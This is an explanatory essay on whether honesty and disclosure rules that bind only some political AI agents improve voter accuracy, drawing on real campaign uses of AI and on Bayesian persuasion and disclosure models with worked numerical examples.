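# Can Honesty Rules for Some Political AI Agents Help Voters When Other Agents Are Unregulated?

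## What a partial honesty rule for political AI agents is

A political AI agent is an AI system that speaks to voters, or makes material for them, on behalf of a candidate, a party or an interest group. A partial honesty rule requires truthfulness or disclosure from some political speakers or their AI agents but not from others. Such a rule can come from a legislature, a telephone regulator, the terms on which an AI company sells its models, or a campaign's own promise. An agent is bound if the rule covers it and free otherwise. The rule's coverage is the share of bound agents among all those a voter may meet.

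In the United States, honesty rules cover some political AI agents but not others. People who work in campaigns disagree about whether an incomplete rule would leave voters better informed or only put the campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage.

### What the agents do today

The most visible use is advertising. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican running for the US Senate in Georgia, released an ad in which an AI-generated Senator Jon Ossoff said he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff never said this, as Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported, and Collins defended the ad by saying the White House does the same.

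Using AI to converse with voters is newer. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal judge Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, the group said in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant made a difference. Convos, the company that built it, supplies campaigns with chatbots that work entirely from a candidate's website, past remarks or favorite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026).

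In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a Republican strategist explained that a human usually writes the opening text and the AI takes over when somebody replies. One vendor told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a few of which lasted hours. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used chatbots to text voters before the November midterms despite calling himself "personally pretty against AI". AI agents were not yet making persuasion calls in April, when a Republican operative told Axios that they would eventually phone voters to win them over to the party's candidates.

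### Four duties that share one name

People use the word honesty for at least four duties:

- to state nothing false;
- not to mislead with true statements;
- to reveal relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts the speaker's own side;
- to reveal what the speaker is, who pays for it and what it wants.

An invented case shows how much they differ. In March, State Senator Dana Hale voted against a $40 million flood relief bill because she wanted a bigger one. In April she voted for a $60 million bill, which passed. Her opponent missed both votes. A property developer who backs the opponent pays for a chatbot that answers voters' questions about flooding.

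If the chatbot texts that Hale has never voted for flood relief, it states a falsehood. If it texts that Hale voted against the flood relief bill in March, the statement is true, but most readers will still conclude that she opposed relief. Adding the April vote would make the picture of Hale fair, but the agent would still be withholding relevant evidence if it didn't tell the voter that the other candidate missed both votes. It could include that too and still sign itself "Megan from Neighbors for Dry Basements", hiding both the software and the developer. An agent can also lie after announcing that it is an AI paid for by Hale's opponents.

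Philosophers and economists draw similar lines. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a page of extracts from the philosopher, defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. It counts misleading truths as deception, along with deliberately withholding facts in a way that leads someone to a false conclusion. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, notes that identifying a lie requires only the accepted meaning of the words, while identifying deception requires an account of how the audience interprets them. This difference matters for enforcement because an election official can quickly check Hale's March vote against the record, but proving what voters inferred from it would take a survey or an argument.

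Real campaigns provide cases of each kind. Collins attributed invented words to Ossoff. In September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered remarks Talarico had made. Some were taken out of context and others were reworded, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, so the ad mixed misleading truth with misquotation. A speaker can also hide their aim. Swenson and Bauer (2025) traced ads that seemed to praise the Democratic-backed judge Susan Crawford as a "progressive champion" to a group backed by Elon Musk, which intended them as attacks. The Wisconsin assistant, by contrast, introduced itself as virtual and was open about which side it supported. But it used only data from Defend Our Courts, so a voter who asked it about Taylor's weak points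 could learn only what her supporters had chosen to include.

### Why rules reach only some agents

Campaign law usually applies to a particular type of speaker, but voters hear from several types at once. A spokesperson for Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign "can't control the activity of outside groups", so a promise of honesty from Taylor would not have covered the assistant that texted a million people on her behalf.

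Which political AI agents a rule covers also depends on location. As of June 2026, no federal law regulated AI-generated political ads, while more than 30 states had some kind of statute, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). NPR reported that North Dakota and California require a campaign to say in its first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, but a vendor can hold the same conversation with a voter across the state line without the notice. Federal election law also overrides much state regulation of races for Congress and the presidency, so a state rule may bind a candidate for governor but not, or not clearly, a U.S. Senate candidate on the same ballot. Courts limit state rules too, and Wiley Rein notes that they struck down laws in California and Hawaii for making no exception for satire.

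Other rules depend on the technology used. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, treats an AI-generated voice as an "artificial" one. Under the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide*, a campaign needs prior consent to place such a call to a cellphone but not to a landline. The conservative group Club for Growth asked in August 2026 for permission to call cellphones without consent, and the agency invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Although this rule concerns consent rather than truth, it shows how the same message, sent without consent, can be lawful on a landline and unlawful on a cellphone.

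Honesty rules are hardest to enforce against foreign operators. Fines and lawsuits only work against a defendant a court can reach, and a court can't reach an operator who is abroad and uses a false name.

### What AI companies permit

Most campaigns rent their AI, so the companies that host the models also set rules for its use. These companies' policies differ more than one might expect.

OpenAI bans some campaign uses of its services even when the content is accurate. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit anyone from using the services to produce campaign messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public-facing campaign chatbot. The ban applies even if a person reviews the messages before they are sent, and it covers all users, whether or not they belong to an official campaign. Staff may still use the services to draft internal memos, analyze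 data or polish a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI confirmed the ban in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), two weeks before the midterms.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* regulates what an agent says and how it presents itself. The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to the tracking site ConductAtlas, has no general ban on campaigning. It forbids false or misleading information about candidates and policies, concealed sponsorship, and automated mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. Any chatbot that deals with the public must disclose that it is an AI. Of the four duties, the policy covers those on falsehood and misleading truths, and most of the one on identity. It does not require an agent to volunteer evidence against its sponsor.

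Other companies' rules are patchier. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, that Mistral and the voice company ElevenLabs have election policies, and that xAI had no clear ones. Meta's terms for Llama, a model that anyone can download, forbid using it to create disinformation. But while a company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts, it can't do this when a campaign runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

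In January 2024, OpenAI banned a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC, an outside group that can raise unlimited money. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

### Accuracy for voters, fairness between campaigns

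Any of these rules can be judged by voter accuracy, which is the probability that a voter makes the choice she would make if she knew the relevant facts. The measure takes her values as given, so two people who know everything about Hale and flooding may vote differently and may both be choosing accurately.

Whether a rule is fair to campaigns is a separate question from whether it informs voters. If only Hale's side must publish its candidate's missed votes, voters know more than they did before, but her supporters have a real grievance. OpenAI's ban treats every campaign that uses its models alike, but it also removes a channel through which some voters might have learned something true. Even a neutrally worded rule on AI can affect the parties unequally, because they do not use AI equally. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), cited by Axios, 64% of Republican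 consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democrats, although these figures include uses other than messages to voters.

The two measures are not fully independent, because unfairness can also make voters less accurate. A voter who does not know that only Hale must report missed votes may conclude that only Hale has missed any, while a voter who knows this can allow for it.

### How a voter can weigh a message

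In formal models of persuasion, a sender supplies information and a receiver acts on it. Here the sender is a campaign's agent and the receiver is a voter. The voter's belief before the message is her prior, and her belief afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior from the prior by taking all the situations in which she would receive this message and finding the share in which it is true.

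Say a voter wants a levee and thinks there is a 40% chance that Hale will vote for one. She will back Hale only if that chance exceeds one half. Hale's agent texts her that Hale supports the levee. The voter knows that the agent always sends this text when it is true, and sends it half the time when it is false. In 100 such cases, 40 texts are true and 30 are false, so her posterior is

0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%.

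She now votes for Hale. When no text comes, she knows that Hale opposes the levee, so she votes against Hale. She chooses correctly in 40 + 30 = 70 cases out of 100. Without any message, she would have rejected Hale every time and been right in 60.

Models differ on where the figure of "half the time" comes from. In cheap talk, an agent can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. An agent that wants the vote regardless of the facts will always claim that Hale supports the levee, so the voter, knowing this, keeps the same 40% estimate. In verifiable disclosure, the agent can withhold evidence, such as a signed pledge from Hale, but cannot fake it. A voter who knows that supporters have such pledges will take silence as evidence that Hale does not support the levee. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) treats these two cases as the ends of a continuum, between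 which lying is possible but carries a penalty.

Bayesian persuasion assumes instead that the sender commits in advance to how its messages will depend on the facts, and that the voter knows the commitment. A campaign would meet this assumption if it published its chatbot's instructions and could not change them. Its best plan is to send the text in all 40 true cases and in just under 40 of the 60 false ones, which keeps the voter's posterior just above one half when she receives it. Hale then wins the vote in nearly 80 cases of 100. Although the voter reasons perfectly, she is right in about 60, almost no better than if she had heard nothing.

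### The case for a partial rule and the case against

Supporters of a partial rule can start from that calculation. If a rule stops Hale's agent from ever sending the false text, the voter's accuracy on the levee rises from 70% to 100%, whatever the other campaign's agent sends. They can argue that she needs only one reliable source and can discount the rest, so a rule that covers half the agents is much better than no rule.

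The argument assumes that a voter can tell which agents are bound by the honesty rule. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even with an AI that claimed to give good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that." A voter in that position has to trust every text to the same limited degree, so a bound agent gains little credibility by being accurate.

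Opponents argue that partial honesty puts those who comply at a disadvantage. AAPC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules* (2024), a letter opposing the FCC's proposed disclosure rule, describes two hypothetical campaigns that call people to urge them to vote. One uses an AI copy of its candidate's voice, with the candidate's consent, and must say so at the start of the call. The other plays an ordinary recording and doesn't have to announce anything. The voter may hang up on the first campaign before the message begins. The disadvantage could be greater under a rule that requires accuracy, because the settings that made chatbots most persuasive also made them less accurate in experiments reviewed in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

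Both campaigns in the AAPC's example are honest, so the example directly shows unfairness between them. That unfairness harms voters if those who hang up miss true information they would have used, or if they believe something false that an unregulated rival tells them instead.

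## A worked example: one voter, truthful agents and agents free to lie

The dispute over partial rules is largely about how many agents a rule binds and whether a voter can recognize them. A small numerical example illustrates both.

A challenger is running against an incumbent. He is sound if the voter would choose him knowing all the relevant facts, and unsound if she would prefer the incumbent. Before hearing any message, she correctly puts the chance that he is sound at 0.4, so in 100 such elections, 40 challengers are sound. She elects him if she thinks that chance is at least 0.5, so a tie goes to the challenger. His agent knows whether he is sound, wants him elected either way, and can tell her "sound" or "unsound".

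If she hears nothing, she rejects him every time and is right in 60 elections out of 100, so her accuracy without information is 0.6. A rule is useful to her only if it raises her accuracy above that.

### When the voter knows which agent is bound

Suppose a rule requires the agent to tell the truth, and the voter knows about the rule. She hears "sound" about the 40 sound challengers and "unsound" about the other 60, and she believes both messages. The challenger wins 40% of the time, and the voter's accuracy is 1.

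Now suppose she knows that the agent is free to lie and that its messages are cheap talk. Like Hale's agent in the levee example, it will make its claim whatever the facts are, so her belief stays at 0.4 and she rejects the challenger. He never wins, and her accuracy is 0.6. In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) proves that, in general, if a sender always wants the same action and can say anything without penalty, no message will persuade a rational receiver who was not already going to take that action. The freedom to lie doesn't help this agent, and it hurts the 40 sound challengers, who lose because their agents have no way to be believed.

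A free agent can recover its influence by committing to a plan in advance, as Hale's agent could with the levee. The standard treatment, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and still convicts 60% of the time.

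The challenger's agent can do the same. Say it commits to endorsing every sound challenger and a fraction x of the unsound ones. After an endorsement the voter's belief is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x),

which reaches 0.5 as long as 0.6x is no more than 0.4, so the agent sets x at 2/3. It makes 40 true endorsements and 40 false ones, and the challenger wins 80% of the time. No other plan does better, because a rational voter's beliefs must average out to her prior. If her belief is at least 0.5 in a share w of elections, the average is at least 0.5w. That can't exceed 0.4, so w can't exceed 0.8.

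The voter is again right about 60 challengers: the 40 sound ones and the 20 unsound ones whom the agent did not endorse. She gains nothing from the endorsements, because following one is worth exactly as much to her as ignoring it. *Informativeness and Trust in Bayesian Persuasion* (Deori and Kulkarni, 2024) calls limits of this kind "trust constraints", meaning that a message persuades only if it is true at least as often as it is false. With 40 true endorsements and 40 false ones, the agent just meets this limit.

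The result doesn't depend on the voter choosing the challenger when she is indifferent. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender can count on the full commitment payoff if every action the receiver might take is her only best choice at some belief. This condition holds here because the voter would certainly elect a challenger she knew to be sound and reject one she knew to be unsound.

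### When the voter cannot tell

Real voters seldom know which kind of agent they are dealing with. Let q be the coverage of the rule, so that a message comes from a bound agent with probability q. Bound agents tell the truth, and free agents always say "sound". A voter who hears "unsound" can be certain, because only a bound agent would say so. "Sound" reaches her in all 40 of the sound cases and in 60(1 − q) of the unsound ones, which makes her belief

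0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − q)).

This probability reaches 0.5 when q reaches 1/3. If q is below 1/3, she ignores the message and her accuracy stays at 0.6. If q is above 1/3, she believes the message and is wrong only when a free agent vouches for an unsound challenger, so her accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6q, which is 0.7 when q is 1/2.

If she could tell the agents apart, half the messages would leave her at 1 and half at 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Because she can't tell which agents are bound by the rule, she gets only half the benefit it could have given her, and at lower coverage she gets none.

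| Coverage | She can tell who is bound | She can't tell, but knows the coverage | She believes every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The effect on campaigns is larger. At a coverage of one half, a challenger with a bound agent wins 40% of the time, while a challenger with a free agent always wins. The challenger with a free agent never won when the voter could identify the agent as free. Now she can't tell it from the bound agents, whose truthfulness is her only reason to listen to any agent. If coverage is below one third, even a sound challenger with a bound agent loses, because the voter can't distinguish the bound agent's true endorsement from the same endorsement by free agents. Opponents of partial rules are right that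 this is unfair to the campaigns that comply, but at a coverage of one half the voter is also better informed.

Even a long conversation may not expose the free agent. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022), receivers see an endless stream of messages from a sender who is either truthful or "single-minded", meaning that it wants the same action regardless of the facts. The truthful sender passes on signals that are each 75% accurate, so if the news is good, about three-quarters of its messages are favorable. The single-minded sender ignores its signals and produces favorable messages at random, three-quarters of the time. If the news is good, receivers can never tell the two streams apart. A receiver trusts the favorable stream only if her prior exceeds (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), where λ is the probability that the sender is truthful. With a prior of 0.4, λ has to exceed 1/3, the same threshold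 as with a single text.

Cheng and Hsiaw also let receivers pay to check the facts. Checking doesn't make the single-minded sender honest, because its false message still works on everyone who decides not to check. A strong enough concern for its reputation can make it honest. This concern is more likely to work on a party that will contest the next election than on a group set up to fight this one.

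The threshold also depends on what free agents want. A foreign operator might prefer that voters choose badly, whoever wins. If a free agent working for such an operator always reported the opposite of the truth, the voter should act on "sound" only if coverage were at least 0.6.

### Misjudged coverage

So far the voter has known the value of q. Suppose instead that she thinks it is 0.5 when it is really 0.1. She then believes every agent that says "sound". Of the 60 unsound challengers, 54 have free agents that say this falsely, and she elects all 54. She is right only about the 40 sound challengers and the six unsound ones with bound agents, so her accuracy is 0.46. If she had ignored the agents and rejected every challenger, her accuracy would have been 0.6.

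The opposite mistake does less harm. If she thinks coverage is 0.1 when it is 0.5, she ignores a message she should have believed and scores 0.6 instead of 0.7, but she is no worse off than with no messages. A partial rule therefore harms voters when they overestimate its coverage. If a state announced that it had outlawed deceptive chatbots but its law covered only one agent in ten, voters could end up worse informed than if the state had done nothing.

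The answer depends on how those voters behaved before the rule. A naive voter, who already believed every text, had an accuracy of 0.4 when all agents were free to lie. A rule with a coverage of 0.1 raises her accuracy by six points, to 0.46. The same rule lowers a skeptic's accuracy by 14 points if it leads her to start trusting the texts.

Naive voters also affect what free agents say. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2015) find an equilibrium in which senders inflate their language and deceive the naive receivers. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds senders who may be honest, which is closer to a rule that binds only some agents. In this model, strategic senders exaggerate and strategic receivers discount what they hear, sometimes so heavily that they respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate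 action. The worked example can't show this because it has only two messages. If agents could express more degrees of praise, free agents could cluster at the strongest claims, and voters might then take a bound agent's accurate "fairly good" as a sign that its candidate is weak.

### Favorites and underdogs

Suppose instead that the voter thinks the challenger is sound with probability 0.6, and again she has the odds right. With no message, she elects him every time and makes the correct choice 60% of the time. If she knows his agent is free to lie, she ignores it and he still wins every time. If she knows it is bound to tell the truth, he wins only when he is sound, which is 60% of the time. A candidate who would already win therefore gains nothing by committing to honesty, and Little makes the same point about a sender in this position.

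| The challenger's agent | Wins with a prior of 0.4 | Wins with a prior of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Free, and the voter knows it (cheap talk) | 0% | 100% |
| Free, with a commitment the voter knows | 80% | 100% |
| Bound, and the voter knows it | 40% | 60% |
| Free, and she can't tell (coverage 0.5) | 100% | 100% |
| Bound, and she can't tell (coverage 0.5) | 40% | 60% |

Compared with cheap talk, the honesty rule lowers the favorite's chance of winning by 40 percentage points and raises the underdog's by the same amount. A trailing campaign should therefore volunteer for the rule, provided that voters can see it has done so, and a leading campaign should resist it. The underdog would no longer want the rule if it had a better alternative. Its agent would win 80% of the time if it could commit to a plan of its own, and every time if it could make voters believe it was bound by the rule when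 it was not.

The voter is safer with favorites. "Sound" only confirms the choice she was already going to make, while "unsound" comes only from bound agents and corrects her. Her accuracy is therefore 0.6 + 0.4q, which improves on 0.6 at any coverage above zero, even if she can't tell which agents are bound or badly misjudges the coverage.

But that depends on bound agents admitting that their candidate is unsound, and many honesty rules forbid false statements without requiring such admissions. If an unsound underdog's bound agent stays silent about his faults, the voter still rejects him, as she should. If an unsound favorite's bound agent stays silent and she doesn't notice, she learns nothing and elects him. A ban on lying is therefore enough to protect her from an unsound underdog, but against an unsound favorite she also needs either a rule requiring agents to disclose faults or the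 habit of asking why an agent is silent.

### Voters who hear only one side

The incumbent has an agent too. The prior is again 0.4. Suppose a rule requires the incumbent's campaign agent to say truthfully whether the challenger is sound. The rule doesn't cover an outside group that supports the challenger, so that group's agent is free to lie. Of 1,000 voters, 700 hear from the incumbent's agent, and some of them also hear from the group's agent. The other 300 hear only from the group's agent.

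If everybody knows which agent is bound, the 700 have an accuracy of 1 and the 300 have 0.6, for an average of 0.88. Supporters of partial rules argue that one reliable source is enough, but this is true only for the people it reaches. If the 300 mistake the free agent for a bound one, their accuracy falls to 0.4. The average is still 0.82, far above the 0.6 that everyone would have had with no rule and a healthy distrust of all agents. Judged by the average alone, the rule would look like a success, even though it harmed 300 people.

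Campaigns also choose whom to contact. The group behind the Wisconsin assistant texted voters it had identified as undecided, and a free agent has an incentive to seek out people whom a bound agent isn't talking to. If the free agent worked for the incumbent instead, it would always say "unsound", and voters who believed it would reject the challenger, as they would have done anyway.

### Do people reason like this voter?

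Laboratory evidence suggests that they roughly do. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019), students played a game with the same structure. A ball was drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned money if the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned money for guessing correctly. In one version, with 70 participants, the sender first committed to a plan for its messages, which the receiver could see.

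Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when a message made red more likely than not, and 11% of the time when it left red less likely than not. A perfectly rational receiver would have guessed red 100% and 0% of the time, so people responded to the messages in the right direction but far too weakly. As a rough check, a voter who followed these rates at a hidden coverage of one half would be right about 62% of the time, against 58% with no message. The gain from the rule shrinks from ten points to about five.

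Wording mattered as well as evidence. When a message made red more likely than not, receivers guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue". This suggests that a campaign's plain claim can win some votes beyond what its credibility justifies.

Other versions of the experiment closely resembled hidden coverage. The sender's announced plan determined the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%. Otherwise, the sender could secretly choose another message after seeing the ball. (Their formula gives the same threshold of one third for a prior of 0.4, and a threshold of one half for the urn's prior of one third.) Receivers relied on the announced plan more when it was more likely to apply. But where senders could lie, the amount of information conveyed rose less with this probability than the theory predicts, and receivers were too skeptical when the probability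 was high. Earlier cheap-talk experiments, which Fréchette and colleagues review, had mostly found receivers too trusting.

The experiments thus don't show which mistake voters would make about a partial rule. Their conditions also favored the theory more than an election would, because the participants knew the probability that the sender was bound, whereas campaign texts don't state the coverage of the local honesty law.

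### Can a campaign commit?

The 80% win rate requires a free agent that sticks to its plan even when a lie would help it, and a voter who knows the plan. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of rules that enforce this kind of commitment. American prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favors the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before it begins. A campaign could publish its chatbot's instructions, but it would also need some way to prove that it had not changed them afterward.

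Little doubts that the assumption suits most political persuasion, including campaigns, though he accepts that a small chance of cheating need not matter much. A larger chance can matter a great deal. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a sender announces a plan that governs its message only with some probability, and otherwise it says what it likes. With a prior of 0.4, the challenger in our example wins 80% of the time under this model if that probability is at least one third, but never wins if it is just below one third. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) shows that under a weaker form of commitment, no information gets through if the sender's and receiver's incentives are sufficiently opposed.

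People may also fail to use a commitment they have. The published version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication* attributes part of the gap between theory and behavior to "commitment blindness" among some senders.

The 80% figure is best treated as a ceiling, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a sender more, on average, when the receiver is rational. The free agent that won every time by passing as bound doesn't break this limit, because at a coverage of one half, its 100% and the bound agent's 40% average out to 70%.

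### How a partial rule can hurt the voter

If free agents don't change their behavior and the voter judges the rule's coverage correctly, a partial rule can't make her worse off. Some agents that would have said "sound" regardless of the truth now tell the truth. She can still ignore every message and score 0.6, and she will change her vote only when the odds favor it.

The rule can therefore harm the voter only if she misjudges the coverage or if agents change what they say in response to it. In this example, such a change can't push a well-informed voter's accuracy below 0.6, but it can eliminate her gain. Suppose the rule requires a bound agent only to follow its published instructions, which makes it predictable but not necessarily honest, and the campaign writes those instructions. At a coverage of one half, free agents endorse all 30 of their unsound challengers. The campaign can then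 tell bound agents to endorse 10 of their 30, which brings the false endorsements to 40. The voter's accuracy returns to 0.6, whereas a rule requiring the truth would have raised it to 0.7.

When the receiver has more than two options, tighter commitment can even leave the receiver worse off. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a firm that can make a large investment, a small one or none, guided by a report that a head of state commissions from the central bank. If the bank always follows the announced plan, the leader chooses one that gives the firm an expected profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank follows the plan only two-thirds of the time, the firm is warier of the report, so the leader has to commission a fully revealing one to get a large investment. The firm's expected profit then rises to 1/3.

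Making lies easier to catch can backfire in a similar way. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender addresses an audience whose members can pay to verify what they hear. When verification becomes cheaper, the sender's best public message becomes less informative. Adding sources doesn't always help either. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that a receiver can be worse off with more senders when disclosing evidence is costly. In both cases, senders can do harm by revealing less, without saying anything false.

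## How a free campaign responds when its rival must disclose evidence

A ban on lying still lets a campaign leave out facts that hurt it, so a stricter rule would make the agents it covers reveal what their campaign knows. If such a rule covers only one campaign, the benefit to voters depends partly on how the other responds. The free campaign may reveal either more or less evidence than before.

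Economists study this choice with models of verifiable disclosure, in which an agent can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

### When silence gives the answer away

A disclosure rule is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose any state senator can get a certificate showing what share of votes they attended. Attendance is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and voters prefer senators who attend more. If voters assumed that a senator who published nothing had the average attendance of 50%, every senator above 50% would publish. The silent ones would then average 25%, so everyone above 25% would publish too, and the average among those still silent would fall to 12.5%. This continues until only a senator who never attended has no reason to publish, so voters learn everyone's attendance without a law. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analyzed it in 1981.

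The same could happen with honest agents. Suppose an auditor inspects campaign chatbots and certifies the truthful ones. If the certificate were cheap, impossible to forge and open to every honest campaign, those campaigns would get it, and voters would distrust any agent without one. Voters could then tell honest agents from the rest, which they usually can't do under a partial rule.

Voluntary certification can fail for several reasons. *Verification Required* (2026) points out that checking takes resources and that many attributes can't be verified at all, which lets senders be ambiguous again. Unraveling also requires senders who gain from every improvement in the voter's opinion. A favorite gains nothing by committing to honesty, as the worked example showed, so voters can't conclude much if its agent has no certificate.

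Voters may also fail to treat silence as a bad sign when they should. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reviews earlier laboratory experiments in which unraveling was incomplete because receivers were too optimistic about what senders had withheld. When one of those experiments added competition between senders, senders disclosed more and receivers did better, although receivers judged silence about as generously as before.

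### Rivals who can expose each other

If voters don't hold a campaign's silence against it, its rival can still supply the missing information. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, ask when competition reliably does this, and begin with an example in which it fails.

Two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm can publish a test that tells every consumer whether its drug will work well for them, or it can publish nothing. If both stay silent, each sells to 25% of consumers, and if both publish, each sells to 34%. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%, because the consumers who always buy choose the rival's drug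 when they learn that the tested one won't work well for them. Each firm sells more by staying silent whatever its rival does, so both stay silent.

Suppose a rule makes only the first firm publish. The second stays silent, since 40% is better than 34%. The first firm's sales fall from 25% to 20%, the handicap that opponents of partial rules warn about. But consumers do much better. The share of all consumers who end up with a drug that works well for them rises from 10% when both firms are silent to 28% when one must publish and 36% when both must.

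If each firm could also test its rival's drug, each would want to expose the other, and consumers could learn everything without a rule. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalize this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected". It holds if, whatever the others reveal, each sender can on its own bring about any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. Competing senders then never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Without the condition, competition reduces information under some preferences.

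A campaign can get some of the evidence about its rival, but not all of it. State Senator Hale's votes are on the public record, so her opponent's agent can text them to anyone, but only her own campaign can reveal what she promised donors in private. A disclosure rule is therefore most useful for evidence that the other side can't get.

Competition may encourage openness even when each sender can speak only about itself. *Competition in Information Disclosure* finds that a sender facing a stronger opponent discloses more aggressively, and that disclosure becomes complete as the number of senders grows without limit. But Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out another's information with useless messages, a strong assumption for agents that can send millions of texts.

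Opposed interests can produce an even stronger result. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders for whom one's gain is always another's loss, such as two politicians competing for a single vote. Each sender chooses a study before anyone knows what it will find, and the voter sees all the results. Unless the senders' payoffs take a special linear form, the voter learns the truth in every equilibrium.

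Either side can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation. Because their interests are opposed, neither can get more. Suppose the incumbent's study leaves some doubt. A voter who is 70% sure that the challenger is sound will certainly elect him, whereas full revelation would defeat him 30% of the time. The challenger can design a study that sometimes produces a result strong enough to keep the voter more than 50% sure he is sound, whatever inconclusive evidence the incumbent shows. He would then do better than under full revelation, so doubt can't remain in equilibrium.

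This argument requires that the voter see both studies and that the senders have a wide choice of what to study. Ravindran and Cui show that competition can reduce information when that choice is very limited. According to Li and Norman's *Sequential persuasion*, senders who speak one after another can't reveal more than senders who speak at the same time.

### A laboratory test

Wu and Ye tested how much a second sender helps in an experiment with 197 students. As in the urn experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, the sender wanted the receiver to guess red whatever the ball's color. The box held three red balls and seven blue. The sender could choose an accurate detector, a noisy one that also reported 20% of blue balls as red, or no detector. The receiver saw both the sender's choice and the detector's report.

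In a second version, another sender earned money if the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's detector and report, then chose from a mirror-image set of options. In theory, the threat of a reply should have made the first sender choose the accurate detector every time.

The evidence would have allowed a perfect reasoner to guess correctly 87.9% of the time with one sender and 95.6% with two. Actual receivers were right 86% and 93% of the time. Competition helped them but didn't produce full revelation. The first sender's use of the noisy detector fell from 66% to 48%, but it remained the most popular choice. Players who moved later made enough mistakes that the noisy detector earned the first sender as much as the accurate one.

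The second sender's evidence accounted for 73% of the improvement, and better behavior by the first sender accounted for the other 27%. The split was even when Wu and Ye excluded students who often chose no detector, a choice that suggested they hadn't understood the game. Either way, voters who don't hear from a rival miss much of the benefit it brings.

### Evidence a campaign may not have

Unraveling worked in the attendance example because voters knew that every senator could get a certificate. A real campaign may have no evidence to disclose. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models this possibility. Each sender has evidence only with some probability, and a sender without any can't prove that it has none. Voters therefore can't tell a campaign that is hiding bad news from one that has no news.

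A sender can also face two kinds of cost. A disclosure cost is what it loses by revealing evidence, for example by paying for legal review or giving competitors its secrets. A concealment cost is what it loses by withholding evidence, for example through a fine or a scandal when someone finds out. Only the difference between the two matters, so a sender has either a net disclosure cost or a net concealment cost.

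In this example, a challenger is sound with probability 0.5. Voters differ in how sure they must be that he is sound before they back him, with cutoffs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If they all think there is a 41% chance that he is sound, 41% vote for him. His campaign wants the largest possible vote share, which matches the model's assumption that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. A cost of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to losing ten points of vote share.

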